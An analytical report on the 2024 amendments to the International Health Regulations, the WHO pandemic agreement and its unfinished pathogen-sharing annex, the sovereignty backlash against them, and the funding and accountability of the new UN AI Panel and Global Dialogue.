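- It calls for rapid and equitable international action involving whole governments and societies.

The phrase "at high risk" allows a declaration before a pandemic has arrived. But the new alert has little legal effect under the Regulations, because the Director-General may issue the same kinds of recommendation as in any other international emergency, and states have the same duties. The alert would have much more effect under the pandemic agreement, where it would entitle the WHO to a share of vaccine production.

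Each state must also name a National IHR Authority to coordinate its work under the Regulations. This is a domestic office, and the government decides where to put it. It can be the same office that already handles communication with the WHO. WHO's letter to governments, *Information regarding the amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2025), suggests locations ranging from the office of the head of state to a health ministry's international department.

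The amendments brought equity into the Regulations, which had mainly dealt with detecting disease and limiting disruption to trade. In an emergency, the WHO must now work to remove barriers to vaccines, medicines and other health products, and help states get them according to need. States agree to help, but only "subject to applicable law and available resources". The WHO must also give a state the technical file on a product within 30 days of a request, if the manufacturer has consented. A wealthy government could probably keep its vaccines for its own people without breaking any of these rules.

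A new Coordinating Financial Mechanism will study what countries need, tell them which funds exist, help them apply and try to attract voluntary contributions. It has no money of its own, and no state has to pay into it. Poorer countries have binding duties to build laboratories and disease surveillance, but the outside help they need still depends largely on voluntary contributions, as do the WHO's own programmes.

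Finally, the amendments set up a committee of all the states party to the Regulations to help implement them. It must meet at least every two years, and its first meeting was due within a year of the amendments taking effect. Before this, the Regulations had no body for promoting compliance. But the committee is "facilitative and consultative in nature only", so it can discuss why a country has no working surveillance system but can't punish the country for it. Its members must agree on its working rules by consensus.

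The amendments left the WHO dependent on governments for information and did not give it the powers of publication and access that the independent panel on the pandemic had recommended. The WHO can still only offer to help assess an outbreak. If the government refuses and the risk is serious, the WHO may share what it knows with other states. It may publish what governments have told it in confidence only under limited conditions, one of which is that other information about the outbreak is already public.

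### Proposals that governments dropped

Governments submitted their proposals in 2022, and KFF describes the later negotiations as narrowing the list. Some proposals went much further than the final text. One would have deleted "non-binding" from the definitions of the WHO's recommendations. Another would have had states recognise the WHO as the coordinating authority in an international emergency and promise to follow its recommendations. Together, these could have made WHO advice to quarantine travellers a legal duty, though with no penalty for breaking it.

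A third proposal would have removed the principle that states apply the Regulations with full respect for human rights and put equity and similar principles in its place. All three proposals failed. Both definitions still include the word "non-binding", and the human rights principle remains, with equity and solidarity added. People who warned in 2023 that WHO advice might become binding were describing a real proposal, but governments had rejected it by June 2024.

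The United States had asked for graded warnings to replace the all-or-nothing emergency declaration, and for a way to improve compliance. It got weaker versions of both. Members added a warning level above the existing emergency but none below it, although a lower level might have been more useful in January 2020, when the WHO had no formal way to issue a milder warning. For compliance, they created a committee that cannot impose penalties.

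### The opt-out rule

Most treaties bind only the states that choose to join, but under the WHO's constitution, regulations on the spread of disease bind every member that doesn't object in time.

The deadlines run from the day the WHO formally notifies governments of a change, which can be months after the Assembly votes. In 2024 the WHO first had governments check the text in six languages, then sent the notification on 19 September, three and a half months after the vote. Except in the last row, the dates below come from that letter, WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). The dates in the last row fall 12 months after the amendments take effect, which is the limit set in the Regulations.

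| Step | Most states | Four states with the older deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| The Assembly adopts the amendments | 1 June 2024 | 1 June 2024 |
| The WHO notifies governments | 19 September 2024 | 19 September 2024 |
| Last day to reject them or make a reservation | 19 July 2025 | 19 March 2026 |
| The amendments take effect | 19 September 2025 | 19 September 2026 |
| Latest date for changing national law, if a state asked for extra time | 19 September 2026 | 19 September 2027 |

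The four states have different dates because they used the same rule to reject an earlier change. In 2022 the Assembly cut the time for objecting from 18 months to 10, and the time before changes take effect from 24 months to 12. The old periods still apply to the four states. KFF gives 18 months as the deadline for all members, but it applies only to these four.

A government can reject all the amendments without giving a reason or getting permission, and it then stays under the previous version of the Regulations. Accepting them with exceptions, called reservations, is harder because other states have six months to object. If at least a third of them do and the government won't withdraw the reservation, the Assembly can vote to reject it as incompatible with the purpose of the Regulations. Rejecting all the amendments is therefore simpler than entering a reservation to one article, which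 gives governments an incentive to reject them all even though the system aims to include every country.

Several governments, including the United States, rejected the 2024 amendments, so two versions of the Regulations are in force at once. In its 2025 letter, the WHO therefore asked ports to accept a captain's health form under either its old or its new name, and asked states to accept both the old and the new model of the international vaccination certificate.

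The opt-out rule lets changes take effect without waiting for every country's parliament to ratify them. Waiting could leave gaps for years, and disease would still spread through countries whose parliaments were slow or distracted. But the rule also lets a government take on new legal duties without a vote in its parliament. This is easier to defend when the duties are modest, as most of these are.

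### The pandemic agreement

Members adopted the pandemic agreement under a different article of the WHO's constitution, which covers ordinary treaties. Adoption requires a two-thirds vote of the Assembly, but the treaty binds only states that later ratify it or formally accept it in some other way.

On 19 May 2025, 124 states voted for the pandemic agreement in committee, none voted against and 11 abstained, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. The full Assembly adopted it the next day. Support was narrower than the lack of opposing votes suggests, because another 59 of the 194 members did not vote.

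The World Health Assembly's *WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2025) covers more than the Regulations do. It deals with preventing pandemics, including by reducing the risk of diseases passing from animals to people, and with producing and distributing vaccines, drugs and tests. Its wording is full of qualifications. For example, states must have plans for prevention and surveillance, but this duty is "subject to the availability of resources" and takes their national circumstances into account.

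One of the firmer duties requires each state to adopt a policy on attaching conditions to its grants for developing pandemic products, so that poorer countries can get these products in time and at a fair price. The conditions might include licences for manufacturers in developing countries. Such a policy could make a difference, since governments paid for much of the research behind the COVID-19 vaccines, but each government decides which conditions to include.

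The agreement is weaker on sharing technology. Governments should encourage companies to share their know-how "as mutually agreed", which a footnote defines as "willingly undertaken", so companies can refuse. The rules on hoarding are also weak. States only have to "consider" setting aside part of their purchases for countries in difficulty, and they "should avoid" national stockpiles much larger than they need.

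The agreement also says that nothing in it gives the WHO Secretariat, including the Director-General, authority to change or prescribe a country's laws or policies, or to make a country take specific actions, such as banning travellers, requiring vaccination or imposing lockdowns. PAHO's *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement* (2025) quoted the clause in the official announcement, and IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* also singled it out.

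The clause is mainly there to reassure people. It changes little legally, because no other part of the agreement would have given the Secretariat these powers. The amended Regulations have no equally blunt clause, although they, unlike the agreement, bind states by default. They recognise each state's "sovereign right to legislate" and define recommendations as advice, which has much the same effect but takes more explaining.

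### The unfinished annex

The agreement's most ambitious part is a system for sharing dangerous viruses and bacteria, their genetic sequences and the benefits of using them. Under Article 12 (WHO, 2025), manufacturers that join the system would sign binding contracts with the WHO. In a pandemic emergency, they would aim to give the WHO rapid access to 20% of the relevant vaccines, drugs and tests as they produced them. They would donate at least half of that, or 10% of production, and the WHO could buy the rest at affordable prices. The WHO would distribute these products according to risk and need.

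Governments left most of the details to an annex, including which pathogens the system covers and what the contracts require. No state can sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex. The agreement then takes effect 30 days after 60 states ratify it, according to Nation Dates NZ (2026), which reproduces a WHO page. If a pandemic began before then, the WHO could ask for vaccines but would have no contracts under this system.

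The main dispute is about when the obligations begin. A country that discovers a new virus can use it to bargain only until it shares the genetic sequence. Once the sequence is in an open database, a company on another continent can start designing a vaccine without dealing with that country or the WHO. Many developing countries therefore want users to accept a binding contract before they can access the sequence. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) reports that more than 80 states submitted draft contracts of this kind in December 2025.

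The European Union and other industrialised countries reply that most people who look at a sequence will never sell a product. They say that imposing full obligations at the start would slow research, burden small companies and encourage users to get their data elsewhere. A contract could probably meet much of this objection by requiring payment or vaccines only from those who later sell a product. It would still end anonymous access to the data, a change that Pakistan, for one, wants.

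Negotiators were supposed to finish the annex in time for the Assembly of May 2026 but failed, so the Assembly allowed them to present it either to a special session in 2026 or to the regular Assembly in May 2027. It also instructed them to develop legally binding contracts between the WHO and users of the system, which Buder thinks makes it harder to fall back on voluntary promises. Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan (2026), in *PABS negotiations extended; legal certainty stressed by developing countries*, blame the delay largely on rich countries' reluctance to accept contracts at the point of access. They write for the Third World Network, which takes the developing countries' side, but Buder also describes contracts as one of the main points of dispute.

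In July the African states and the EU each presented a model for the system. Both include a network of laboratories coordinated by the WHO, identifiers for tracing samples, and binding contracts. Under the African model, the countries that provide samples and raw data would keep control of them. The EU's model would build on existing laboratories and databases and allow different kinds of access.

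Progress since then has been slow. In September negotiators were still discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential and which laboratories and databases could take part (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). In early November Anne-Claire Amprou, France's ambassador for global health, joined the leadership of the talks (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). The latest round ended on 13 November without a finished annex. The target is May 2027 (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*), so a special session this year is now very unlikely.

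That Assembly is also due to review how the amended Regulations are working. Even if the Assembly adopts the annex, the agreement seems unlikely to take effect before 2028, because 60 governments would still have to ratify it.

### The WHO's powers under each text

The WHO comes closest to giving orders when it makes requests, because states have a legal duty to answer some of them. If a state doesn't answer, the WHO can complain and in some cases warn other states, but it can't impose a penalty.

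| The WHO may... | Regulations before the amendments | Amended Regulations | Pandemic agreement, once in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare | An international emergency | The same, and a pandemic emergency | Nothing new; it relies on declarations under the Regulations |
| Recommend | Measures on travel, quarantine, vaccination and trade, as non-binding advice | The same, with health products now mentioned explicitly | No new emergency measures; the WHO gives technical support, mostly on request |
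| Request | Confirmation of a reported outbreak, with a first reply due in 24 hours; a rethink of strict travel measures; support for its response | The same, and help with access to health products, as far as law and resources allow | Vaccines, drugs and tests that manufacturers have agreed by contract to supply |
| Order a state to do | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, and a clause rules it out explicitly |

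## Why did the two agreements provoke a sovereignty backlash?

The backlash came mostly from anger at how governments had handled COVID-19 and from a wider distrust of international bodies. The two agreements gave the WHO little new power, and the best-known claim against them, that the WHO could order lockdowns, was false. Critics had a stronger case when they objected to how the amendments became law.

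### How the opposition grew

The opposition began before governments had agreed on any text. In January 2022 the United States proposed 13 amendments to the International Health Regulations, while member states were starting work on a pandemic treaty. Many people on Twitter feared that the WHO would interfere in countries' sovereignty. DW, a German broadcaster, rated the claim false because member states were writing the treaty themselves and would have to ratify it. In mid-2022 Business Recorder, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that observers saw a well-organised disinformation campaign in several countries, though they couldn't tell who was behind it or what it was for.

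Politicians soon took up the cause. Since 2022, Ron Johnson, a Republican senator from Wisconsin, has promoted a bill that would require the US Senate to approve any WHO pandemic treaty. In Britain, more than 150,000 people signed a petition for a referendum on such a treaty, and Parliament debated it in April 2023. Late that year, New Zealand's new coalition government rejected the Assembly's 2022 amendments, which only shortened the deadlines for future changes.

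In January 2024 Tedros said a "torrent of fake news, lies and conspiracy theories" was putting the treaty talks at risk. The title of UnHerd's *Why is the WHO calling critics 'conspiracy theorists'?* (2024) suggests that critics resented the label.

Pressure increased that spring as the talks neared their deadline. In April several members of Israel's parliament asked their government "to stop the harm to the country's sovereignty", according to *IHR amendments and the "pandemic agreement" an Israeli perspective*. On 1 May all 49 Republican senators urged President Biden to withdraw his support for both texts and to send any pandemic agreement to the Senate. A week later, 22 Republican state attorneys general wrote to him in similar terms, arguing that the American constitution leaves most health policy to the states. Louisiana passed a law denying the WHO jurisdiction in the state, but this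 changed little because the WHO already had no jurisdiction there.

The Assembly adopted the amendments by consensus on 1 June 2024, but Third World Network reported that several governments had not committed to accepting them. Slovakia dissociated itself from the amendments without explaining why. Russia stressed the right to reject them. Iran, Switzerland, Argentina and the Holy See said they would first review them at home, and the United Kingdom and the Netherlands left the decision to their next governments.

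The American position changed with the presidency. On his first day back in office, Trump ordered his secretary of state to "cease negotiations" on the pandemic agreement and declared that neither it nor the amendments would bind the United States. In May 2025, when the Assembly met to adopt the agreement, the conservative campaign group CitizenGo parked a protest bus outside the UN in Geneva (Devex's *Is the pandemic treaty a 'UN power grab'?*). Slovakia insisted on a vote. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the American health secretary, told the Assembly by video link that other governments should leave the WHO too.

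The last dispute before the deadline for rejecting the amendments was in Austria. The right-wing Freedom Party proposed a motion against them, titled "Never again a corona regime", which the Austrian Parliament (2025) voted down on 9 July. Nine days later, the United States and Italy formally rejected the amendments.

### Which states rejected the amendments

*Update from the World Health Organization*, by WHO officials Shideed and Barragán Montes, lists the version of the Regulations that applied to each state in early 2026. Palestine joined the Regulations in December 2025, bringing the total to 197 parties.

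| Version in force | States |
|---|---|
| With the 2022 and 2024 amendments | 184 states |
| With the 2022 amendments only | Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, Czech Republic, Israel, Italy, Philippines, United States |
| With neither | Iran, Netherlands, New Zealand, Slovakia |

The nine states in the middle row rejected the 2024 amendments, though Canada has since withdrawn its rejection. The four in the last row had rejected the 2022 amendments, so they had until March 2026 to decide on the 2024 ones. The table doesn't show their decisions. A state that accepted the amendments with a reservation to one article would count among the 184.

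The nine countries have about a tenth of the world's people, but not all nine joined the backlash. A government whose parliament hasn't finished considering the changes has to reject them or be bound by them. That probably explains Austria's rejection, because its parliament had just declined to call for one. Brazil had co-hosted fundraising events for the WHO and is unlikely to have joined a campaign against it. The United States, Italy, Israel and Argentina objected most clearly on grounds of sovereignty.

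Even formal letters may not give a government's reasons. Italy's health minister, Orazio Schillaci, simply notified the WHO of "Italy's rejection of all adopted amendments", the Italian news agency 9Colonne reported. The deputy foreign minister, Edmondo Cirielli, called it "absurd and dangerous" for Italy to give up part of its "healthcare sovereignty" to an organisation that he said had shown its limits during COVID-19 (C-Fam's *U.S. Rejects International Health Regulations Championed by Biden, With Italy and Israel*).

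### The critics' case

The fullest official statement of the case came from Kennedy and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, on 18 July 2025. In a joint statement published by HHS, the American health department, they made five main complaints:

- Governments had developed the amendments "without adequate public input".
- The wording was "vague and broad", which could lead to responses built around political ideas such as solidarity instead of fast and effective action.
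- WHO "directives" would have "undue influence" on American health policy.
- The amendments encouraged countries to control health information in ways that could stifle scientific debate, and compelled them to adopt digital health documents.
- They did too little about the WHO's susceptibility to political influence and censorship, especially from China.

Kennedy and Rubio concluded that health policy should reflect the will of the American people, "not unelected global actors".

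Other critics focused on consent. The Israeli legislators warned that the WHO would gain broad powers "without an official vote and without an appeal process". Sebastian Lukomski of CitizenGo told Devex that in a crisis he wanted "our governments, who we elected, to call the shots". The senators argued in their letter of May 2024 that the Assembly could not lawfully vote that month, because the Regulations required members to receive the final text four months in advance and they had not.

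These complaints make a reasonable case even without the claim that the WHO can give orders. A single official, whom no voter chose, can declare an emergency against the advice of his own experts. His recommendations then affect what the public, the press and other governments expect a government to do. A government can become bound by new rules on these matters by doing nothing, and in this case governments finished writing the rules on the day they adopted them.

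### The defenders' case

Tedros replied that member states had written and adopted the amendments themselves, and that the WHO had never been able to impose lockdowns or travel bans. Cullinan (2025), in *US Rejection of International Rules on Health Threats is Based on 'Inaccuracies'*, also reported that the United States had been a vice-chair of the group that negotiated the amendments. The Biden administration's delegation had stressed that it would not accept anything that undermined American sovereignty.

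According to *The United States Endorses Amendments to the International Health Regulations* (2024), the United States and forty other members first proposed revising the rules, and the United States endorsed the resulting amendments in 2024. It rejected the same amendments about 13 months later.

The United States helped negotiate the amendments, which is good evidence that the WHO did not impose them on it. This answers the complaint about public input less effectively, because a government can negotiate a text for two years without consulting its citizens.

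### Claims about the WHO's powers

The joint statement referred only to "undue influence", but the press release issued with it, HHS's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), claimed that the amended rules would let the WHO "order global lockdowns, travel restrictions, or any other measures it sees fit". That is false, because the WHO can only give non-binding advice.

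HHS didn't respond when FactCheck.org asked which provision it meant, according to *RFK Jr., HHS Wrong About WHO Power Under Updated Global Health Regulations*. Kennedy conceded in a video that many of the amendments were non-binding, but said countries would find them hard to resist "as a practical matter".

Rejecting the amendments also did little to protect the United States from the powers Kennedy described. The country is still bound by the earlier version of the Regulations, which already lets the Director-General declare an emergency and recommend quarantine or vaccination. If those recommendations were binding, Americans would already have to follow them.

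The claim about digital documents is wrong too. Under the amended rules, a health document may be digital or on paper, and Berman, the health law scholar, confirmed to FactCheck.org that states can keep using paper. She also found no provision for the global health IDs, vaccine passports or central medical database that Kennedy had mentioned in his video. (The Regulations do let countries require travellers to prove that they have had a yellow fever vaccination, but they did so long before COVID-19.)

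Kennedy and Rubio's worry about speech had more basis. The amended Regulations add "addressing misinformation and disinformation" to the abilities that every state must develop. Lawrence Gostin, a Georgetown University law professor who helped draft the amendments, said they promote accurate information and that nothing Kennedy had said was true. He was right that the amendments don't require censorship, since a health ministry can address a rumour by publishing better information. But they don't specify which methods are acceptable, and a government that wanted to silence critics could cite them. Adding a sentence to protect lawful debate would have been an easy way to answer this objection.

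The complaint about vague wording is also partly right, but most of the vagueness protects governments. For example, the duty to help other countries get health products is vague because governments wanted room to refuse. The definition of a pandemic emergency, however, uses phrases such as "at high risk" that leave a lot to the Director-General's judgement.

On China, Gostin accused Kennedy of trying to "have it both ways" by condemning the WHO for having enforcement powers and for lacking them. The two complaints are in some tension, but one can consistently want the WHO to be able to demand information about an outbreak and to have no say over how countries respond to it. The American proposals of 2022 had aimed for clearer and more transparent reporting. The amendments did little to force a secretive government to share data, so Kennedy and Rubio were right about that weakness. But respect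 for sovereignty protects China from WHO investigators as well as the United States from WHO orders.

Opponents made similar claims about the pandemic agreement. Three days after the Assembly adopted it, *Newly Adopted WHO Pandemic Pact Is a Step Toward 'Global Surveillance Superstate'* (Johnson, 2025) said that the agreement authorised "social measures" such as lockdowns and mask mandates. Governments could already impose these under their own laws, and the agreement denies the WHO any authority to require them. Johnson also wrote that the agreement requires the transfer of vaccines, but the planned system would take vaccines only from manufacturers that sign contracts.

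### How much pressure does advice create?

Kennedy's fallback claim, that countries find it hard to resist non-binding advice, deserves a more careful answer, and Berman partly agreed with it.

Experiments in the United Kingdom and the United States give some support to this. *No Entry in a Pandemic* (Kobayashi 2023) found that telling people about the WHO's advice against closing borders, and about their country's legal obligations, substantially reduced support for closures, while a greater threat from the disease increased it only mildly. So the WHO's advice can change public opinion, which governments care about.

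During COVID-19, however, many governments closed their borders against the WHO's advice. Kobayashi examined media coverage and suggests an important reason was that people didn't know about this advice. WHO advice seems to put real pressure on governments, but they can easily escape it. In this case the pressure was also against restrictions, whereas the campaigners feared that the WHO would impose them.

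A declaration can also have effects not set out in the Regulations. In 2009 several European governments had vaccine contracts that took effect when the WHO declared an influenza pandemic. The pandemic turned out to be fairly mild, and some governments were left with millions of unused doses. Those governments had chosen to tie their contracts to a WHO decision, but their taxpayers still had reason to care how the WHO made it.

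### Complaints about procedure

The Regulations require the Director-General to send members the text of any proposed amendment at least four months before the Assembly considers it. The WHO circulated more than 300 proposals from governments in late 2022, well before the deadline, but negotiators kept rewriting them until 1 June 2024, the day the Assembly adopted the final text.

The WHO complied with the rule if "proposed amendment" means only the original proposals, but broke it if the term also covers the final wording. Including the final wording would stop members from making any compromise in the last four months before adoption, which seems impractical. But counting only the original proposals lets members adopt wording that ministries and parliaments have barely seen.

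The same argument came up in Vienna, where Freedom Party members said the late changes had made the adoption unlawful. An opponent answered that having a say meant changing a text in response to feedback. Gerhard Kaniak of the Freedom Party replied that the rule of law means keeping to your own rules (Austrian Parliament (2025)).

I think Kaniak had a point, but a limited one. The rule exists to protect member states, and they adopted the amendments by consensus. Most of them then had more than 13 months, until July 2025, to read the final text and reject it. The late changes did more harm to legislators and the public, who had no chance to examine the final wording before their governments endorsed it.

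HHS also called the process "rushed", a charge that is harder to defend. Even C-Fam, a conservative group that opposed the amendments, described "two years of difficult negotiations". But most of the bargaining took place in private, and publishing hundreds of competing proposals is a poor substitute for letting people comment on a near-final draft.

The amendments do bind any state that fails to object by the deadline. South Centre (2025), a research organisation of developing countries, contrasts them with the pandemic agreement, which binds a state only after ratification. Countries accepted the opt-out rule when they joined the WHO, and they can reject a change simply by sending a letter. But a parliament that wants a vote must hold it before the deadline, and in 2022 members had shortened the time most states have to object. The change was badly timed because the WHO already faced accusations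 that it was bypassing parliaments.

Critics are also right that one official declares emergencies. In July 2022 Tedros declared one over mpox although most of his expert committee had advised against it. He broke no rule, and the declaration produced only recommendations. Requiring the committee's agreement would answer the complaint, but it could also delay declarations, and the WHO had already been slow to declare emergencies over Ebola in 2014 and COVID-19 in 2020.

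| Claim | Judgement |
|---|---|
| The WHO can order lockdowns | False |
| States must adopt digital health documents | False |
| The amendments require censorship | False, but the wording on misinformation leaves methods open |
| WHO advice puts pressure on governments | True to some extent, though many ignored it during COVID-19 |
| The amendments do too little about secretive governments | True |
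| Members did not get the usual notice of the final text | Arguable; they had notice of the original proposals |
| Silence counts as consent | True of the amendments, false of the pandemic agreement |
| One official can declare an emergency | True |

### What caused the backlash?

The growth in the WHO's formal authority is a weak explanation for the backlash. Members gave the WHO much more authority in 2005, under the same opt-out rule, when they let the Director-General declare international emergencies and use reports from sources other than governments. The United States accepted those Regulations with a reservation about its federal system, and no campaign comparable to the later one followed. The 2024 amendments added less authority but met far more resistance, so something other than their content must explain the difference.

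COVID-19 is the obvious candidate. Health Policy Watch's *Anti-WHO Convoy Heads to Geneva* describes the protest's organisers as mainly American far-right groups. One was the Brownstone Institute, which names the policy response to the pandemic as its "motive force". Senator Johnson mentioned closed schools and businesses and vaccine mandates when he explained his opposition to the amendments. The Austrian motion had the "corona regime" in its title, and Austria's government had briefly made vaccination compulsory for most adults in 2022.

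National and local governments, not the WHO, had imposed these measures, but people who felt that officials had ignored them during the pandemic were unlikely to welcome an agreement about managing the next one.

Distrust of China reinforced this, particularly among American conservatives. In spring 2020, when Trump was accusing the WHO of covering up for China, a Pew Research Center survey found that Democrats were about twice as likely as Republicans to say the WHO had handled the outbreak well. This partisan divide existed almost two years before the United States proposed its amendments.

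Misinformation spread, and some of it eventually came from the American government. Finch (2024) and her co-authors, who had advised the WHO's leadership, described a sustained worldwide disinformation campaign based on false claims about sovereignty and the forced seizure of medical supplies. British public health leaders wrote a joint letter defending the treaty, and David Lalloo, head of the Liverpool School of Tropical Medicine, said misinformation must not stall it (LSTM).

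It is harder to know how many minds the false claims changed. Evidence that groups coordinated doesn't show that they created the opposition, since campaigners for all sorts of causes coordinate. People who already distrusted the WHO were probably more willing to believe that it was planning to take over. Finch and her co-authors accepted that some of the unease about speech and intellectual property was legitimate, but Tedros and others didn't separate those concerns from the false claims when they talked about lies and conspiracy theories.

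The war in Gaza also contributed to the backlash in Israel. *IHR amendments and the "pandemic agreement" an Israeli perspective* attributes much of the hostility to a belief that the WHO sided with the Palestinians and had done too little for Israeli hostages. Some Israelis feared that the new rules might require their country to act against its own security interests.

The backlash was also part of a more general revolt against international rules. Ramesh Thakur, in *WHO Pandemic Accords Are Badly Flawed*, groups the two texts with agreements on immigration and climate change, as projects that "technocratic elites" agree on and populists rebel against. This fits the American case well, since the officials who rejected the amendments were also leaving other international bodies. The United States later objected to the UN AI Panel, which had nothing to do with COVID-19.

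The American reversal is probably the best evidence about what caused the backlash, because the government changed between June 2024 and July 2025 while the text stayed the same.

### Did dependence on donors feed the opposition?

Critics of the WHO often focused on its donors' influence. Campaigners who wanted to portray the WHO as captured could cite real facts, such as the Gates Foundation's billions or the anonymous gifts made through the WHO Foundation.

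But dependence on donors doesn't explain the backlash well. If it did, the countries with the least influence over donors would have led the backlash. African states had much more reason to resent earmarking than the United States, which had been the WHO's largest donor for years, yet they mostly wanted the pandemic agreement to go further. The timing doesn't fit either, because gifts had supplied most of the WHO's money since well before the 2005 revision, which caused no comparable backlash.

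American officials mostly had the opposite complaint about money, that paying more had not given their country more control. The joint statement of July 2025 doesn't mention donors. But Trump's withdrawal order objected that the United States paid too much compared with China, and Kennedy told the Assembly that China had gained undue influence although the United States had historically supplied most of the money.

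The WHO's dependence on voluntary contributions seems mainly to have given opponents arguments. It may also have made the WHO's reassurances less convincing, especially to people on the left who worry about corporate power, but nobody appears to have surveyed opponents of the two agreements about their reasons. An agency funded entirely by dues would still have faced opposition from Senator Johnson and the Freedom Party, though it would have had one less accusation to answer.

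### What the backlash changed

The backlash's clearest effect on the texts is the pandemic agreement's clause ruling out WHO orders to states. Between the working draft of July 2022 and the proposal of April 2024, negotiators had also made sovereignty the leading principle and weakened several duties on equity and human rights. The WHO resolution that adopted the amendments to the Regulations expressly recognised each state's right to reject them.

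The campaign was only part of the reason for this. Governments usually protect their freedom of action when they negotiate, and rich ones had commercial reasons to resist duties to share vaccines and technology. The reassurance also failed to persuade committed opponents, as Ben Johnson's article showed within days.

The backlash had a modest effect on participation. Most states accepted the amendments, including Russia, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, which had all left their decision open in 2024. The pandemic agreement is stuck for a different reason. Chatham House's *The Pandemic Agreement may weaken, rather than strengthen multilateralism* (2025) describes it as "in limbo" because of unresolved questions about sharing pathogens and vaccines, which mainly divide richer countries from poorer ones.

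The damage to the WHO's standing is more serious. CIVICUS Lens' *Pandemic Agreement* argued that the American exit hurt the WHO's legitimacy and signalled to other populist governments that they could leave. So far only Argentina has followed, although Hungary was considering leaving in 2025. The WHO relies on persuasion, so it also loses influence in remaining member countries if their citizens stop trusting its advice.

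Even statements with no legal force now attract opposition. In October 2026 the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration on preparing for pandemics by 153 votes to 3. The United States, Israel and Argentina voted against it, and New Zealand and Paraguay abstained. Diplomats had hoped to adopt it by consensus in September, but objections forced a vote, according to Arete News' *U.N. adopts pandemic declaration as global health divisions deepen* (2026). Italy, Brazil and the other states that had rejected the amendments did not join the three in voting no.

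## Who pays for the UN's AI bodies, and to whom do they answer?

The UN's first AI bodies have no budget of their own. The UN lends them staff, and a few donors supply money and in-kind help. They answer mainly to the UN General Assembly, which can question them and decide whether they continue but doesn't edit what they publish. Several of the WHO's problems also appeared in the AI bodies' first year, though nobody has shown that a donor changed a finding.

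### What the General Assembly created

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), by consensus. The resolution set up two bodies.

The UN AI Panel has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. It publishes a yearly report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and shorter briefs when it sees a need. It reviews existing research but can't prescribe policy or cover military uses.

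The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of up to two days where governments, companies, researchers and campaigners discuss AI and the Panel presents its report. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the next is due in New York in May 2027.

Neither body can make rules, inspect a company or demand data. They are far weaker than the WHO, let alone the international AI agency that some people want. But they are the UN's first attempt to fund this kind of work, and whoever designs a larger body may well start from the same clauses.

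### Two clauses about money

In paragraph 10 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to provide staff support "within existing resources and mandates". In UN budgeting this phrase means members won't pay extra dues for the work, so the staff time has to be taken from other work. In paragraph 11 the Assembly encouraged states, companies, financial institutions, foundations and other donors to make voluntary contributions "that are made public in the interest of full transparency".

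The UN's existing resources were limited. When Secretary-General António Guterres presented his list of experts in February 2026, a reporter reminded him that the UN expected to run out of money in July, the month of the first Dialogue. Guterres replied that he was sure there would be "a lot of possibilities of finding funding" for a purpose of global interest, and that he expected member states to pay the dues they owed (*Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*).

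Paragraph 11 also covers the Dialogue and mentions travel support for people from developing countries. Delegates from poor countries may therefore need to find a donor to attend.

The requirement to make gifts public was added late in the drafting. The second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, from June 2025, invited gifts without requiring anyone to publish them. The next draft, dated 24 June, added the requirement.

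| Subject | Second revision, June 2025 | Third revision, 24 June 2025 | Final text, 26 August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts | Invited from states, companies, foundations and others | The same, but "made public" | As on 24 June |
| Candidates' conflicts of interest | Disclosure encouraged | Disclosure required | Disclosure required |
| Which conflicts | "Actual, potential and perceived" | "All" | "All" |
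| Limits on membership | None | At most two people per nationality, and no UN employees | The same, and at most two per affiliation |
| Updates to the Assembly | Once a year | Up to twice a year | Up to twice a year |

Nearly all these changes made the rules stricter. The exception is in the third row, where negotiators made disclosure compulsory but dropped the reference to perceived conflicts, meaning those that outsiders might reasonably suspect. Suspicion alone can damage a scientific panel, but the final text still covers any interest that "may affect impartiality", so the loss is probably small.

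A larger gap is that no clause requires the UN to publish members' interests, although gifts have to be public. Interests only have to be disclosed in members' nominations and updated after appointment.

### Four donors and no amounts

The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) came out on 1 July. On its last page, the Panel's secretariat thanked the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder. Without them, it wrote, the Panel "would not have been able to carry out its responsibilities". So existing resources were not enough even for the Panel's first four months. The staff list on the same page has two people under "Fundraising & Logistics".

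A week later, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the UN had not stated any amounts or conditions, or separated money from help in kind. They stressed that these omissions were not evidence of capture.

The Panel's list names contributors but omits the amounts, so it probably does not satisfy paragraph 11, under which the contributions, rather than the contributors, should be public. The WHO does better, since it publishes what each contributor gave. The WHO Foundation discloses amounts but withholds most of the names.

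The amount each donor gave matters because there are so few donors. With four donors, at least one must have supplied a quarter or more of the total, and one could have supplied nearly all of it. A reader of the Panel's report can't tell whether the Panel could survive losing its largest donor.

The Panel's leaders already have to ask for money. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs it, briefed the General Assembly on 19 June 2026, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). He said an April retreat in Madrid was vital to finishing the report on time and the Panel would need more such meetings, and he asked governments to keep funding them. Hosting the retreat may have been part of Spain's contribution, but the UN hasn't said whether it was.

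Donor countries don't seem to have bought seats on the Panel for their nationals. Germany, the United States and China each have two nationals on it, and of the three only Germany is a declared donor. Japan and Spain, also donors, have one each, like 32 other countries.

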